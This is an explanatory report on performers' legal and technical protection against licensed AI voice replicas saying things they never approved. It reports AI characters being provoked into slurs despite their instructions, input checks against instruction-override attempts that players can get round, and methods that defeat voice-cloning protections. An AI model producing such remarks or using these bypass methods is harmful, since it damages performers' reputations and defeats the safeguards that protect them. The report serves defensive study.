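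The governments that negotiated the Beijing Treaty also narrowed the right to object to modifications, in an agreed statement that WIPO publishes with the treaty. Ordinary editing or dubbing, in a use the performer authorised, doesn't in itself count as a modification, and a change must be objectively and substantially harmful to the performer's reputation. A slur in a famous actor's voice could meet that standard, but an innocuous joke could not.

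It is harder to say whether a replica's new sentence modifies a performance at all. Suppose the actor recorded the line "I would never burn down that café" and the studio used software to remove the word "never". She has a strong claim, because the studio changed a recorded performance and reversed its meaning. If a language model writes a new sentence and the voice model speaks it, there is no original line to compare it with. Her recordings taught the model how she sounds, but the new sentence need not contain any part of them. Denmark's Ministry of Culture took a similar view in the comments to its *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, noting that no international copyright treaty protects performers against imitation.

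The actor's best reply is that her performance is the whole role. She recorded two thousand friendly lines, and players now hear them beside slurs from the same character in the same voice. Audiences do experience a character as a whole, but the wording of the treaties weakens her argument. The Berne Convention, which gives authors a similar right, also covers "other derogatory action" in relation to a work. The performers' treaties leave that phrase out, which suggests that their protection applies only when someone has changed the performance itself. No court appears to have decided whether a replica's new speech counts as such a change.

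The Beijing Treaty came into force on 28 April 2020, including in China (Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, *Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances Comes into Force in China Today*, 2020). Japan, Indonesia, Russia, South Korea and Switzerland have also joined. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it but had not ratified it by 2025. The lack of American ratification is a little surprising because, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances*, the compromise on transferring rights to producers avoided any conflict with "work made for hire", the doctrine by which American studios own what their employees create.

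If a country hasn't joined the treaty, its performers may also lack protection abroad, because members only have to protect nationals and residents of other members. James Earl Jones, as an American living in the United States, could not have used the treaty to protect his film performances in China. The 1996 treaty has many more members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, China and India. It is also often more useful to game actors, since many of them record only sound.

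### Four systems, one slur

Beyond what the treaties provide, protection depends on the country. Suppose again that a player tricks the barista into saying a slur and posts the clip. The actor licensed the replica under a contract that described a gentle game. No court appears to have ruled on facts like these, so the table gives only the probable position.

| System | Against the operator | Against the posted clip |
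|---|---|---|
| Denmark, under the 2025 draft | A claim if her consent didn't cover the line | Removal, unless parody protects it |
| EU data protection law | Withdrawal, if the operator relies on her consent | A request for erasure, weighed against free expression |
| United Kingdom | Mainly her contract, plus similar data protection rights | Limited, unless the clip suggests a false endorsement |
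| China | Possibly ending the licence for good reason | A possible claim if listeners can identify her voice |

### Denmark's bill

Denmark has come closest to filling the gap in the treaties, but its law is not yet in force. The ministry's 2025 draft was meant to take effect on 1 July 2026, but no law was in place by then. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). There is no sign that parliament has passed it. The ministry explained its reasoning at length in the 2025 draft, though the October bill may differ in places.

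The draft has two main rules. Section 65a forbids making a realistic digital imitation of a performer's performance available to the public without the performer's consent. Section 73a gives everyone similar control over imitations of their appearance, voice and movements. Both protections last until 50 years after the person's death. Neither rule stops a company from building a replica that it never releases.

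Section 65a avoids the main difficulty with the treaties because an imitation doesn't have to copy any particular performance to be covered. The ministry chose to count the 50 years from death partly because a replica draws on many performances over a long period, so there may be no single performance to count from. The barista's actor wouldn't have to find an original line that somebody had distorted.

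Her own consent could still be an obstacle. The two sections require consent but don't define how specific it must be, and leave the details to the official comments. If she agreed to "a friendly barista who chats with players", a court might have to decide whether that covers the character saying a slur. It might also have to decide whether a reply that only one player heard was available to the public.

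The ministry's comments also allow people to transfer consent, and the right to later use of an imitation, by agreement. A studio can therefore ask for both in a performer's contract, which gives performers a practical reason to share the concern of critics who think copyright is the wrong tool. Those critics are mostly worried about the coherence of copyright law. A question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), a Danish parliamentary culture committee record, cites the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz and asks why a law meant to stop people sharing imitations belongs in a system traditionally meant to support sharing through licences and payment. Communia (2026), which campaigns for wider public access to culture, made a similar objection and reported that the European Commission had echoed several of its points.

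The draft would also give actors who voice game characters less protection than its broad wording suggests. Section 73a covers only imitations that people might confuse with the real person. The ministry excluded imitations in a recognisable fantasy world and, in general, those with a clear label. The section would very likely not cover Fortnite's Vader. Section 65a looks more promising because it covers imitations that people might confuse with a real reproduction of the actor's performance, and players could easily mistake a generated line for a recorded one. But it protects only nationals and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A British or American actor living in their own country would have to rely on section 73a. The new protections would apply only to agreements made after the law took effect.

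The draft would probably help performers most with posted clips. It would provide a legal basis for using the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to deal with reports of illegal content (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A player would need the actor's consent to post a clip of the barista's slur. If the player didn't have it, the actor could report the clip and seek damages, but the player wouldn't face criminal penalties under the new rules.

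The player might answer that the clip was a joke. The draft allows parody, and Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill still allows satire unless it is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. For imitations of performances, the ministry relied on Denmark's existing parody exception, under which courts weigh the joke against the interests of the person whose work it uses. Official comments on that exception say that parody may go too far if, for example, it uses a pornographic context or links the author to racist messages. Those examples are quite close to the replies that Meta's assistant and Vader produced. Stampe accepted that the line would be hard to draw and said courts would have to draw it.

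### Withdrawing consent in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to withdraw consent, which the 2025 video game agreement mostly lacks. Recordings of an identifiable person's voice are personal data, and the Danish ministry noted that an imitation may be too. If a company relies on a person's consent to use their data, that person can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. They can then ask the company to erase the data, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Withdrawal doesn't make past uses unlawful, so it would prevent further slurs by the barista but provide no remedy for earlier ones.

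The actor can withdraw consent only if the studio relies on it, and the studio may have another legal ground. A company can use personal data without consent when it needs the data to carry out a contract with that person. A studio would argue that it can't run a licensed barista character without the actor's voice, and that would usually be a good argument. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's highest court held that this ground applies only if the use is objectively indispensable to the contract. Using the barista's voice to advertise a betting site would fail that test if the contract concerned only a game about a café, but the actor would already have a contract claim over the advert. The right to withdraw would help her most if the character kept breaking its limits, but she would have that right only if the studio relied on her consent. An actor can deal with this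 in advance by negotiating a licence term specifying that it does. No court appears to have decided whether she would then have to repay part of her fee if she withdrew.

The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, so it would give a family like Jones's no general right to withdraw consent on his behalf. Individual EU countries may pass their own rules.

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires a company that uses AI to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, though the disclosure can be discreet in obviously creative or fictional works. The definition covers content that resembles a real person and would falsely appear authentic, so a chatbot claiming to be John Cena would be a much clearer case than Fortnite's Vader. The disclosure duty doesn't give performers any say over what the AI character says.

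France goes further. According to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, the French criminal code covers spreading AI-generated content that represents a person's image or words without their consent, unless its artificial nature is obvious or expressly mentioned. The reference to words is unusual and might help a performer when someone posts a clip of the character. A game's operator could argue that everybody playing knows the barista is artificial, but that is less obvious in a ten-second audio clip posted outside the game.

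### Britain's open letter

In Britain, a performer who licensed her voice depends mostly on her contract. *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes a patchwork of laws in place of a general personality right. Performers' rights attach to recordings, so they may not cover a wholly new performance by a cloned voice. The British version of the moral right may not cover one either, since it concerns modified performances. UK data protection law has kept the right to withdraw consent, with the same weakness.

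A famous performer can also sue for "passing off", a claim against someone who misleads the public in a way that damages another person's goodwill. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), the racing driver Eddie Irvine won after a radio station altered a photograph of him holding a mobile phone so that he seemed to be listening to its broadcasts. If a licensed AI barista with a star's voice praised a real brand of coffee, the star could make a similar argument, provided listeners took the remark as an endorsement. Passing off would do very little for an unknown actor, or against a slur spoken by the character.

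On 30 November 2026, Kate Winslet, Ian McKellen, Olivia Colman and other members of Equity published an open letter asking the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, for new legislation. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) reports 5,000 signatories. The signatories want everyone, not only performers, to have rights over their "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness" to prevent "malicious digital replicas".

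The word "malicious" fits the sexual videos and political fakes that the letter mentions, but it fits licensed characters poorly, because a studio that paid for the barista's voice and tried to keep the character polite bears the actor no malice. If Parliament adopted that wording, the actor might have a claim against the player who provoked the slur but not against an operator that carelessly let it through. A right to control each described use would protect her better.

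The government has not committed to either. In a March 2026 report on copyright and AI, it proposed to explore options that include a new right over digital replicas or personality, and to study approaches abroad. CMS notes that the report named the NO FAKES Act. If Britain copied that bill, performers would gain its ten-year limit on licences and a way to remove unlicensed copies.

### What courts have decided about cloned voices

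In the best-known foreign rulings, the performers had never agreed to a replica. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor surnamed Yin, who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings and passed them to a software company, which used them to make a text-to-speech product. Yin then discovered works on sale in a voice listeners could recognise as Yin's. The court held that a person's rights in their voice extend to an AI version if people can recognise whose voice it is, and that permission to use recordings did not include permission to make an AI voice from them. It awarded Yin 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

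The Beijing ruling supports the distinction between agreeing to a recording and agreeing to a replica. The court did not have to decide what a performer who had agreed to a replica could refuse to let it say.

In August 2025 a Berlin court ruled for an actor known as the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber had used an AI imitation of the voice in two videos and defended them as satire. The court awarded €4,000, the fee the actor could have charged for a licence. That method suits a licensed replica less well than a voice taken without payment, because the operator has already paid and the actor objects to a line she would not have sold at any price.

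Indian courts have acted quickly, but mostly through provisional orders. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against AI tools that reproduced his voice. Such an order can stop a clone before trial, which is what a performer most needs when an AI character based on them says offensive things. But Singh's order rested on the fact that he had never given permission.

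China's Civil Code may offer more to a performer who did give permission. It protects voices by applying its rules on a person's image, under which courts interpret disputed licence wording in favour of the person whose image is licensed. A licence with no clear duration can be ended on reasonable notice. Even under a fixed term, the person can withdraw early for a good reason, though they may have to compensate the other side for losses they are responsible for. If the character kept using slurs after the performer complained, that would seem to be a good reason. China's copyright law also protects a performer's image in a performance from distortion. This is broader than the treaties' reference to modifying the performance itself, and might cover a character's new lines.

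The licensing rules may not apply fully to voices, because the code refers to "protection" of the voice but does not expressly mention licences. No court appears to have used these rules to end a licence for a talking character.

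## Which technical controls limit what a licensed replica may say?

Most of these laws help a performer only after somebody has heard an unapproved line. The operator can act earlier by controlling how freely the character composes its own sentences and which software checks them. Giving the character more freedom improves the conversation but leaves the performer with fewer guarantees about what it will say.

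### From approved lines to free conversation

Under the strictest control, the studio generates every line before release and a person approves each one. For a barista character in a game, that person could be the actor, who would reject any line she disliked. The released game would contain only audio files, with no language model or voice model running. The actor could therefore be sure of every sentence the barista says, and of its delivery too if she heard the audio instead of only reading the text. However, the barista could not say a player's name or answer a question the writers had not foreseen.

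A looser design lets software choose among the approved lines during play, much like the pre-generated system that Mian and colleagues describe. A studio could also have a language model interpret what the player says and return the number of a line, so that it could choose the wrong line but not write a new one. A wrong choice can still be serious. If a player asks whether to vote for the mayor and the barista replies "Oh, absolutely", the actor has approved the words but not the endorsement. She could prevent most such accidents by approving each line only for particular situations and leaving out bare answers like "yes". The looser design would let the barista respond to more of what players say, though regular players would soon hear repeated lines.

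The studio can instead let the language model write new sentences, but only on set topics such as coffee, the café and the town. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, works roughly this way. The developer writes out the permitted turns of a conversation, and the toolkit steers the user's exchanges with the model to follow them. According to *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), the toolkit picks the rule that most closely matches the exchange and enforces it through further prompting, so the limits are not strict and the result can vary.

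With topic limits, the performer can choose which subjects the barista character is supposed to discuss, but not the words it will use. A permitted subject can still lead to a forbidden remark. For example, the barista is most likely to praise a real coffee brand in a chat about coffee. Players would also find that the barista keeps changing the subject.

Free generation with filters, as in Fortnite, allows the most natural conversation. The operator can promise the performer that it will run certain checks, and perhaps provide a measured error rate, but it cannot guarantee what any particular sentence will say.

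A studio can use different designs for different subjects. The barista could chat freely about coffee but switch to approved lines whenever a player brings up an excluded subject. The actor might approve ten polite ways of declining to discuss elections, and the operator would play one of those instead of a refusal written by the language model. This would cost little and keep the language model out of the conversations where its mistakes would hurt her most, but it depends on software recognising that the subject has come up.

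### Instructions and training

When the language model writes freely, the operator's first control is the character's instructions. ElevenLabs' *Guardrails*, the documentation for its conversational voice agents, describes instructions as the main way to control an agent's behaviour. An operator can change them in minutes, and they are probably enough in most conversations. But Vader's swearing showed that the model can break them, and it also follows them less reliably as a conversation goes on.

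*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models could play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were practical requests such as planning a trip. At ten points in each conversation, the model answered the same test questions, and another model graded most of the answers. The characters gradually lost their knowledge, style and consistency, especially during the practical requests, and the models' answers came to resemble those they gave with no character assigned.

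This drift is partly reassuring for a performer, because the characters at first complied with more harmful requests than the plain model did, and refused more of them as they drifted. But a limit written into the character, such as a rule that a barista never talks politics, may fade along with the barista's manner.

Persona drift can begin within eight rounds of conversation, according to research cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). It also depends on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each kind of subject. The models stayed close to their usual assistant persona when helping with code or writing. They moved far from it when the user was working through emotional troubles or asking about AI self-awareness, even though nobody was trying to provoke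 them. The study tested the default assistant, not game characters, but it suggests that a lonely player who confides in a barista character is more likely to hear something unplanned than one who orders a cappuccino.

A model is harder to keep within a script when a player is determined to disrupt it. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 100 interactive stories from film plots and had a simulated player try to rush or undermine each one. A run ended as soon as the narrating model contradicted an established fact, broke a rule of the plot or ignored what the player had done. After 20 turns, the best model, GPT-5.2, had avoided all three errors in only 42% of runs. The study tested for storytelling errors rather than tasteless remarks, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the players who tested Vader were at least as persistent as the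 simulated one.

Operators can sometimes do better by leaving a fact out of the instructions than by forbidding its use. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested 480 scenes containing information that the model could read but the character could not perceive. Across 11 downloadable models, characters used speech they could not have heard or understood about 70 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived but used the hidden information anyway. Five of six proprietary models rarely did so. Giving the model only what the character had observed stopped the leak.

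The barista's operator should therefore avoid an instruction like "never mention that the actor lives in Leeds", which supplies the fact it forbids. If the actor is little known and the instructions don't mention her, the model probably has no information about her to reveal. Leaving a star out of the instructions won't work, because the model will have learned about them in training. Meta's assistant, for example, connected Kristen Bell with Princess Anna.

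The operator can also train the language model further on examples of the character's dialogue. Twelve of the 42 studies that Mian and colleagues surveyed did some further training. A separate paper, *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* (2025), trained small models to play fixed game characters and checked 100 replies from each version against what the character was supposed to know. The share of replies that matched this knowledge ranged from 9% to 93% across versions. Two of the models did worse when trained on more examples.

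Restrictions built in through training are also slow to change. If the actor adds gambling to her list of excluded subjects, the operator can edit the instructions that afternoon, but would need another round of training to build the change into the model.

### Checking the player's words and the reply

An input check examines what the player says before the character answers. ElevenLabs offers one that detects attempts to make an agent ignore its instructions and can end the conversation. Such checks stop some provocation, but they can't stop forbidden remarks the model produces unprompted, and they may mistake an odd but innocent request for an attack.

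ElevenLabs' general output filter covers sexual, violent and politically sensitive material, and operators can add their own rules in plain language. A small language model checks every reply against each of these rules. If a reply breaks one, the system ends the conversation by default, but it can instead generate a new reply, up to three times.

Some voice companies check the text too. WellSaid holds back text that its software flags until the company has reviewed it, and freezes the customer's account while it investigates. That suits a studio preparing lines in advance, but players in a live game would not wait for a moderator, and freezing the account would silence the character for everyone.

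A text filter checks spelling, so it can pass an odd spelling, an invented word or a foreign name that the voice model may then pronounce exactly like a slur. The operator therefore needs to check the finished audio as well. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a system that does this in two ways. One part transcribes the audio and checks the transcript. Another analyses the recording for things a transcript would leave out, such as gunfire or the voice of a child or celebrity. Rules can combine the two, for instance by blocking audio in a public figure's voice only when it contains misinformation.

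Kang and colleagues' system correctly identified both the kind of voice and the kind of content in a set of spoken clips 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Google's Gemini 3 and 29% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. They designed that test, which probably favors their system, though the system also came first on four outside tests by smaller margins. An operator with a licensed replica has an easier job, because it already knows whose voice it is using and needs to check only the words. Checking the words can still miss tone, because the transcript of "He's a wonderful mayor" is the same whether the speaker means admiration or contempt.

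Players can bypass any of these checks with enough effort, so an operator needs to use several and monitor what gets through.

### Half a second of speech

Live speech leaves very little time to check a reply. Operators usually stream it, so the voice speaks the first words while the language model is still writing the rest. Otherwise the player would wait in silence until the whole reply was ready.

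ElevenLabs lets operators run a filter in two modes. In streaming mode, the character can start speaking before the filter has finished, so the player may hear a little audio, often less than half a second, before a block cuts it off. Half a second is about one word at an ordinary speaking pace, which is long enough for a slur. In blocking mode, the character stays silent until the filter has finished, which typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds of delay. ElevenLabs recommends streaming for voice. Google Cloud offers a similar choice for the software that supervises its agents' audio quality.

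That advice makes sense for a telephone line, where pauses are awkward, but it is less convincing for a game. Mian and colleagues found response times of 2.6 to 15 seconds in the research they reviewed, so an extra half second would lengthen even the fastest reply by less than a fifth. Commercial systems may be quicker, but a performer can still reasonably insist on blocking mode, at least for her own rules. The character could cover the pause with an approved phrase like "Let me think".

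Researchers are also trying to check a reply while the model is still writing it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes the difficulty as the ratio of the time the filter takes to decide to the time the model takes to write the next token (a word or part of a word). If the ratio is below one, the filter blocks the reply before the next token reaches the user. If it is between one and two, about one extra token may reach the user.

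*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back each sentence until it has passed a filter. The filter checks one sentence while the model writes the next, so the user shouldn't notice any extra wait after the first sentence. Checking during writing helps less with a game character, whose whole reply may be a single sentence.

Checks on finished audio are slower still. Kang and colleagues' system took 1.4 seconds per clip, and Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds. An operator could run such a check right after the character speaks and flag a bad line within seconds, but the player would already have heard it.

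### Rules that a safety filter doesn't contain

Even a perfect safety filter would leave many performers unprotected, because it looks for hate, sexual content, violence and similar harms. A performer's terms may also forbid an endorsement of the mayor or an advertisement for a brand of oat milk, and most safety filters would pass both. (The ElevenLabs filter for politically sensitive material might stop the one for the mayor, but not the one for the oat milk.)

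*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) compares how well safety filters do on standard safety tests and on custom rules. The researchers prepared 543 test conversations in which a chatbot either followed or broke a list of custom rules, typically about ten. The rules they wrote to train their own filter included "Do not discuss religion" and "Do not give discounts". They scored each filter out of 100 using F1, which falls both when a filter misses violations and when it flags innocent text. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, averaged 72 on six standard safety tests but scored 13 on the custom rules. Another filter, WildGuard, scored 80 and 21.

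DynaGuard, which Hoover and colleagues trained on both custom rules and safety examples, scored 81 and 73. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, scored 70 on the custom rules without special training. So software can enforce a performer's list reasonably well, but only if the operator gives the list to a filter that accepts custom rules.

The performer's terms then have to become rules that a filter can apply. For the barista they might look like this.

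| Term in the contract | Rule for the filter | A reply that should still pass |
|---|---|---|
| No political endorsements | Block any reply that supports or opposes a real candidate, party or ballot question | "I never talk politics at work." |
| No advertising | Block any reply that recommends or criticises a real product or company | "Try our oat latte." |
| No gambling | Block any reply that encourages betting or gives a tip | "I wouldn't bet on the weather." |
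| Nothing about the actor | Block any reply that names the actor or claims that a real person is speaking | "I've lived in this town all my life." |
| No slurs, even in a story or quotation | Block every word on an attached list, whatever it means in context | "He called me something nasty." |

The rule on slurs deliberately ignores meaning, since Vader's slur may have got through because the word meant something else in that conversation. The other rules require judgement, so the examples in the right-hand column are useful. If the studio and the actor agree on such examples before she signs, the operator can test the filter against them, and an arbitrator would have more to interpret than the phrase "no politics".

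Filters do make mistakes of this kind. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with written policies and asked them to list exactly which rules each conversation had broken. With about 16 independent rules, GPT-5.5 got the whole list right in 54% of cases. The figure fell to 35% when the researchers added exceptions and conditions, and to 13% when they rewrote the policies in invented terminology. This test is stricter than filtering requires, because a filter needs to notice only one broken rule to block a reply. But some of the errors should worry performers. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim the chatbot had denied, or had attributed to someone else, as though the chatbot had endorsed it. A filter like that might block the barista's refusal to talk politics.

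A short list of rules with few exceptions is therefore better than a long and subtle one. Checking one rule at a time may also help. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the average score of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a filter model that lets operators write their own rules, more than doubled, although GPT-5.5 barely improved. Separate checks cost more. ElevenLabs evaluates every reply separately against each custom rule and charges for it, so an operator has a reason to resist a list of thirty rules.

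Filters don't always follow the rules they are given. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The filter DynaGuard changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the order of the rules, its accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. It seems to have relied partly on general features of bad text. An operator that adds a rule for a performer should therefore test whether the filter now behaves differently. The filter that Li and colleagues built makes such testing easier because it gives the number of the broken rule with each verdict.

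### Two million lines a day

Published error rates for filters are far too high for a character that holds many conversations. Yu and colleagues ran eight filters, including their own, on five sets of test conversations. They counted how many harmful replies each filter caught within two sentences, and how many harmless replies it wrongly flagged at any point. The results for four of the filters on two of the sets, BeaverTails and WildGuardTest, show how much the error rates depend on the test.

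| Filter | BeaverTails: caught | BeaverTails: wrongly flagged | WildGuardTest: caught | WildGuardTest: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 24.6% | 39.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.4% | 6.4% | 41.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (streaming version) | 76.6% | 10.8% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 7.9% | 88.7% | 4.5% |

Across all five sets of conversations, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. The conversations were about harmful subjects and many were deliberately difficult, so a filter should do better on everyday conversation. But they also tested the kinds of harm these filters are built to catch, and a performer's own rules may be harder to enforce.

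Suppose 40,000 players each hear 50 lines a day from the barista, or 2 million lines in total. If one line in 100,000 breaks the actor's rules and gets past every check, players hear 20 unapproved lines a day, or about 7,300 a year. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable lines, players lose about 20,000 of them a day.

Letting through only one forbidden line in every 100,000 is an ambitious target. If the language model wrote two million lines a day and one in every 1,000 was forbidden, the filter would have to catch 99% of those 2,000 forbidden lines to let through only 20. A filter that caught 90.5% would let through 190.

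The two kinds of error also affect different people. At most one player in 2,000 would hear one of the 20 bad lines on a given day. But each player gets 50 replies, so if the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, about 40% of players would meet at least one blocked reply. At 7.41%, nearly all of them would. Players will complain about a barista who keeps breaking off mid-conversation, while the actor may never learn about the 20 lines. An operator that responds only to complaints will gradually loosen the filter and let more bad lines through.

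These averages assume that mistakes are spread evenly, but players share the tricks that work, so one weakness could produce thousands of bad lines in an afternoon.

### Logs, audits and the off switch

The actor can't tell from outside whether an operator is meeting these figures, so the operator needs to keep records. For each reply, it could log the character's words, the filter's result, which rule was broken, if any, and the versions of the rules, filter and language model. It doesn't need the player's recording. ElevenLabs already logs every violation that triggers one of its custom rules. An operator that has promised not to keep transcripts, as Epic did, would have to make an exception for the character's side of the conversation. Because a character may repeat a player's name or problems, the operator should delete these logs after a few weeks.

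A log of blocked replies omits the forbidden lines that the filter missed. In the example above, the filter would block about 2,000 forbidden lines and 20,000 acceptable ones each day. A reviewer who sampled the log would find that about nine in ten blocked lines were acceptable, but would learn nothing about the 20 forbidden lines that got through.

To find those, reviewers have to sample a great many of the replies that passed. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* lines contains no bad ones, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one line in 100,000 is bad, reviewers would need a sample of 300,000 lines with no bad ones. At five seconds per line, listening to them would take more than 400 hours.

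It would be more practical to run a slower, more careful filter over a large sample of replies each night, and to have people check the ones it flags and the ones players report. The operator should also keep a fixed set of difficult test conversations and rerun it whenever it changes the language model, the filter or the voice. It could add the results to the usage report it already owes a performer under the union contract.

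If the operator finds a problem in the records, it can add a rule, give the character a stock voice, or shut down the voice model. The voice service is the best place for a performer's off switch because every new line passes through it, whichever language model generated the words. Switching it off does not affect clips that players have already saved, though watermarks may help trace some of them.

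Performers who license their voices through a platform may have less control than they expect. ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) covers people who offer a copy of their voice to the company's customers. These owners can turn on Live Moderation, which checks customers' text against prohibited categories, but the addendum says the checks are "not guaranteed" to stop prohibited text. If an owner turns the setting on after customers have added the voice, it applies only to new customers. According to ElevenLabs' *What is Live Moderation?*, the setting may also make the voice slower to respond.

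Withdrawing a voice from ElevenLabs' public library also takes time, because customers who have already added it can keep generating speech until a notice period ends. The owner chooses that period at the outset and can later lengthen it but not shorten it. A longer period may earn a higher rate. An actor who accepted a long period for the extra money could hear the voice say something vile and have no immediate way to stop it. Private contracts, such as those of Epic's actors, may have different terms.

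At 20 misses a day, even a carefully run barista character would break the actor's list repeatedly every day, so no operator would sign a contract that lets her leave without notice for repeated breaches, as suggested earlier. A better trigger would be an audited miss rate above an agreed figure, or the same breach happening again after the operator has reported it fixed. Either could switch the character to a stock voice automatically, and the actor and the operator could then decide whether to bring hers back.

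## Can unlicensed copies of a performer's voice be prevented or traced?

An operator's filters, logs and off switch work only on speech that passes through its own systems. They don't apply if a stranger copies the barista's voice from a gameplay video and runs the copy on their own computer or another company's service. The actor then depends on defences that other people run, most of which work only after the copy has produced speech.

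### How much audio a copy needs

*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that copies a voice from three seconds of speech and is released under a licence that lets anyone download and modify it. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RVCBench*, tested 18 open-source cloning models and found that copies improved quickly as the sample lengthened to about 8 to 12 seconds, after which most models gained little. A game trailer could easily contain that much of the barista's speech.

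Copying a voice doesn't take special equipment either. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a downloadable model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Speaker-recognition software scored how closely two recordings matched, from 0 to 100. The model's copies averaged 81 against the sample they imitated, while other genuine recordings of the same people averaged 74. This comparison favors the model, because a copy imitates one recording while a real person sounds different from day to day. The researchers had also trained the model to do well on the same software, although it scored 80 before that stage.

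A copied voice can sound like the performer and still perform badly. In Jin and colleagues' tests, every model made more mistakes with long texts, and the copies often failed to match the emotion of a script. These flaws might spoil an audiobook, but they would hardly matter in a ten-second clip of the voice saying a slur.

### Altering recordings before release

A performer can try to make her recordings harder to clone by adding faint changes to them. Many cloning models contain a speaker encoder, which turns a sample into a list of numbers describing the voice. The changes are chosen so that the encoder produces numbers closer to someone else's voice. People still hear the actor in the altered recording, but a clone made from it sounds like another person.

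Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, altered 500 recordings from 100 speakers to make the voices harder to copy, then copied them with four open-source models. Three speaker-verification systems, which check whether a voice belongs to a particular person, rejected at least 94% of the copies from two of the models, but only 43% to 68% from the model that was hardest to defend against. Xu had designed the alterations with access to each model's encoder. Against ElevenLabs' commercial system, which the method had not been built to resist, the average rejection rate was 71.5%. An older method, AntiFake, reached 81.8% against the same system but left the recordings sounding much worse, which is a serious drawback for someone who sells her voice.

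Even with 71.5% protection, a copier who tried five altered recordings would succeed at least once about 81% of the time if each had an independent 28.5% chance of working. The true figure may be lower because recordings of the same person probably succeed or fail together to some extent.

A determined copier can also clean the recordings first. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three protective methods against six cloning models. With protection in place, two verification systems accepted fewer than 20% of the copies on average. After the researchers cleaned the recordings with a method they built for the purpose, one system accepted 71% and the other 82%. But Jin and colleagues found that an ordinary noise-removal tool did not restore the quality of the copies, and Xu's alterations survived four simple kinds of cleaning. So protection may well stop a casual copier,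 but an actor can't count on it to stop a skilled and patient one.

*SceneGuard* (2025) addresses this fragility by adding audible background noise that suits the scene. A podcast recorded over café sounds might be harder to copy, but games usually store dialogue as clean voice files, which the *Skyrim* modders used. No method protects recordings that are already public. To protect future ones, the actor would need every studio, podcast and interviewer to alter her voice, since a single unaltered recording would be enough to copy it.

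### Consent checks and blocked voices

A cloning service can ask for evidence that the speaker agreed. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, describes a system in which the speaker must read a consent sentence aloud before the model will copy their voice. The model can learn the voice from that same recording, which makes it harder to use one person's consent to clone another person's voice. Hugging Face advises adapting the sentence if the speaker is allowing the clone to say anything in future. The recording could then document the speaker's consent to a described kind of use as well as to the replica, but it wouldn't show that they had approved particular words.

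In 2025, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products. Its testers tried to copy an employee's voice from existing recordings (IT Brew, 2025). Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that the study relied partly on companies' own accounts, and that some companies didn't reply. These limits matter less for the finding about unauthorised cloning, because the testers made the copies themselves.

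| Product | Consent check in 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A box to tick | Still describes verification only for its Professional Voice Cloning tool |
| Speechify | A box to tick | Also asks for a script, but reportedly doesn't check the words |
| PlayHT | A box to tick | Closed |
| Lovo | A box to tick | No announced change |
| Resemble AI | Live recording, which testers easily got round | No announced change |
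| Descript | Spoken consent statement, somewhat effective | No announced change |

Meta bought PlayHT in July 2025, as Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices*. The service shut down that December and customers lost their voice copies, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page by its competitor ElevenLabs.

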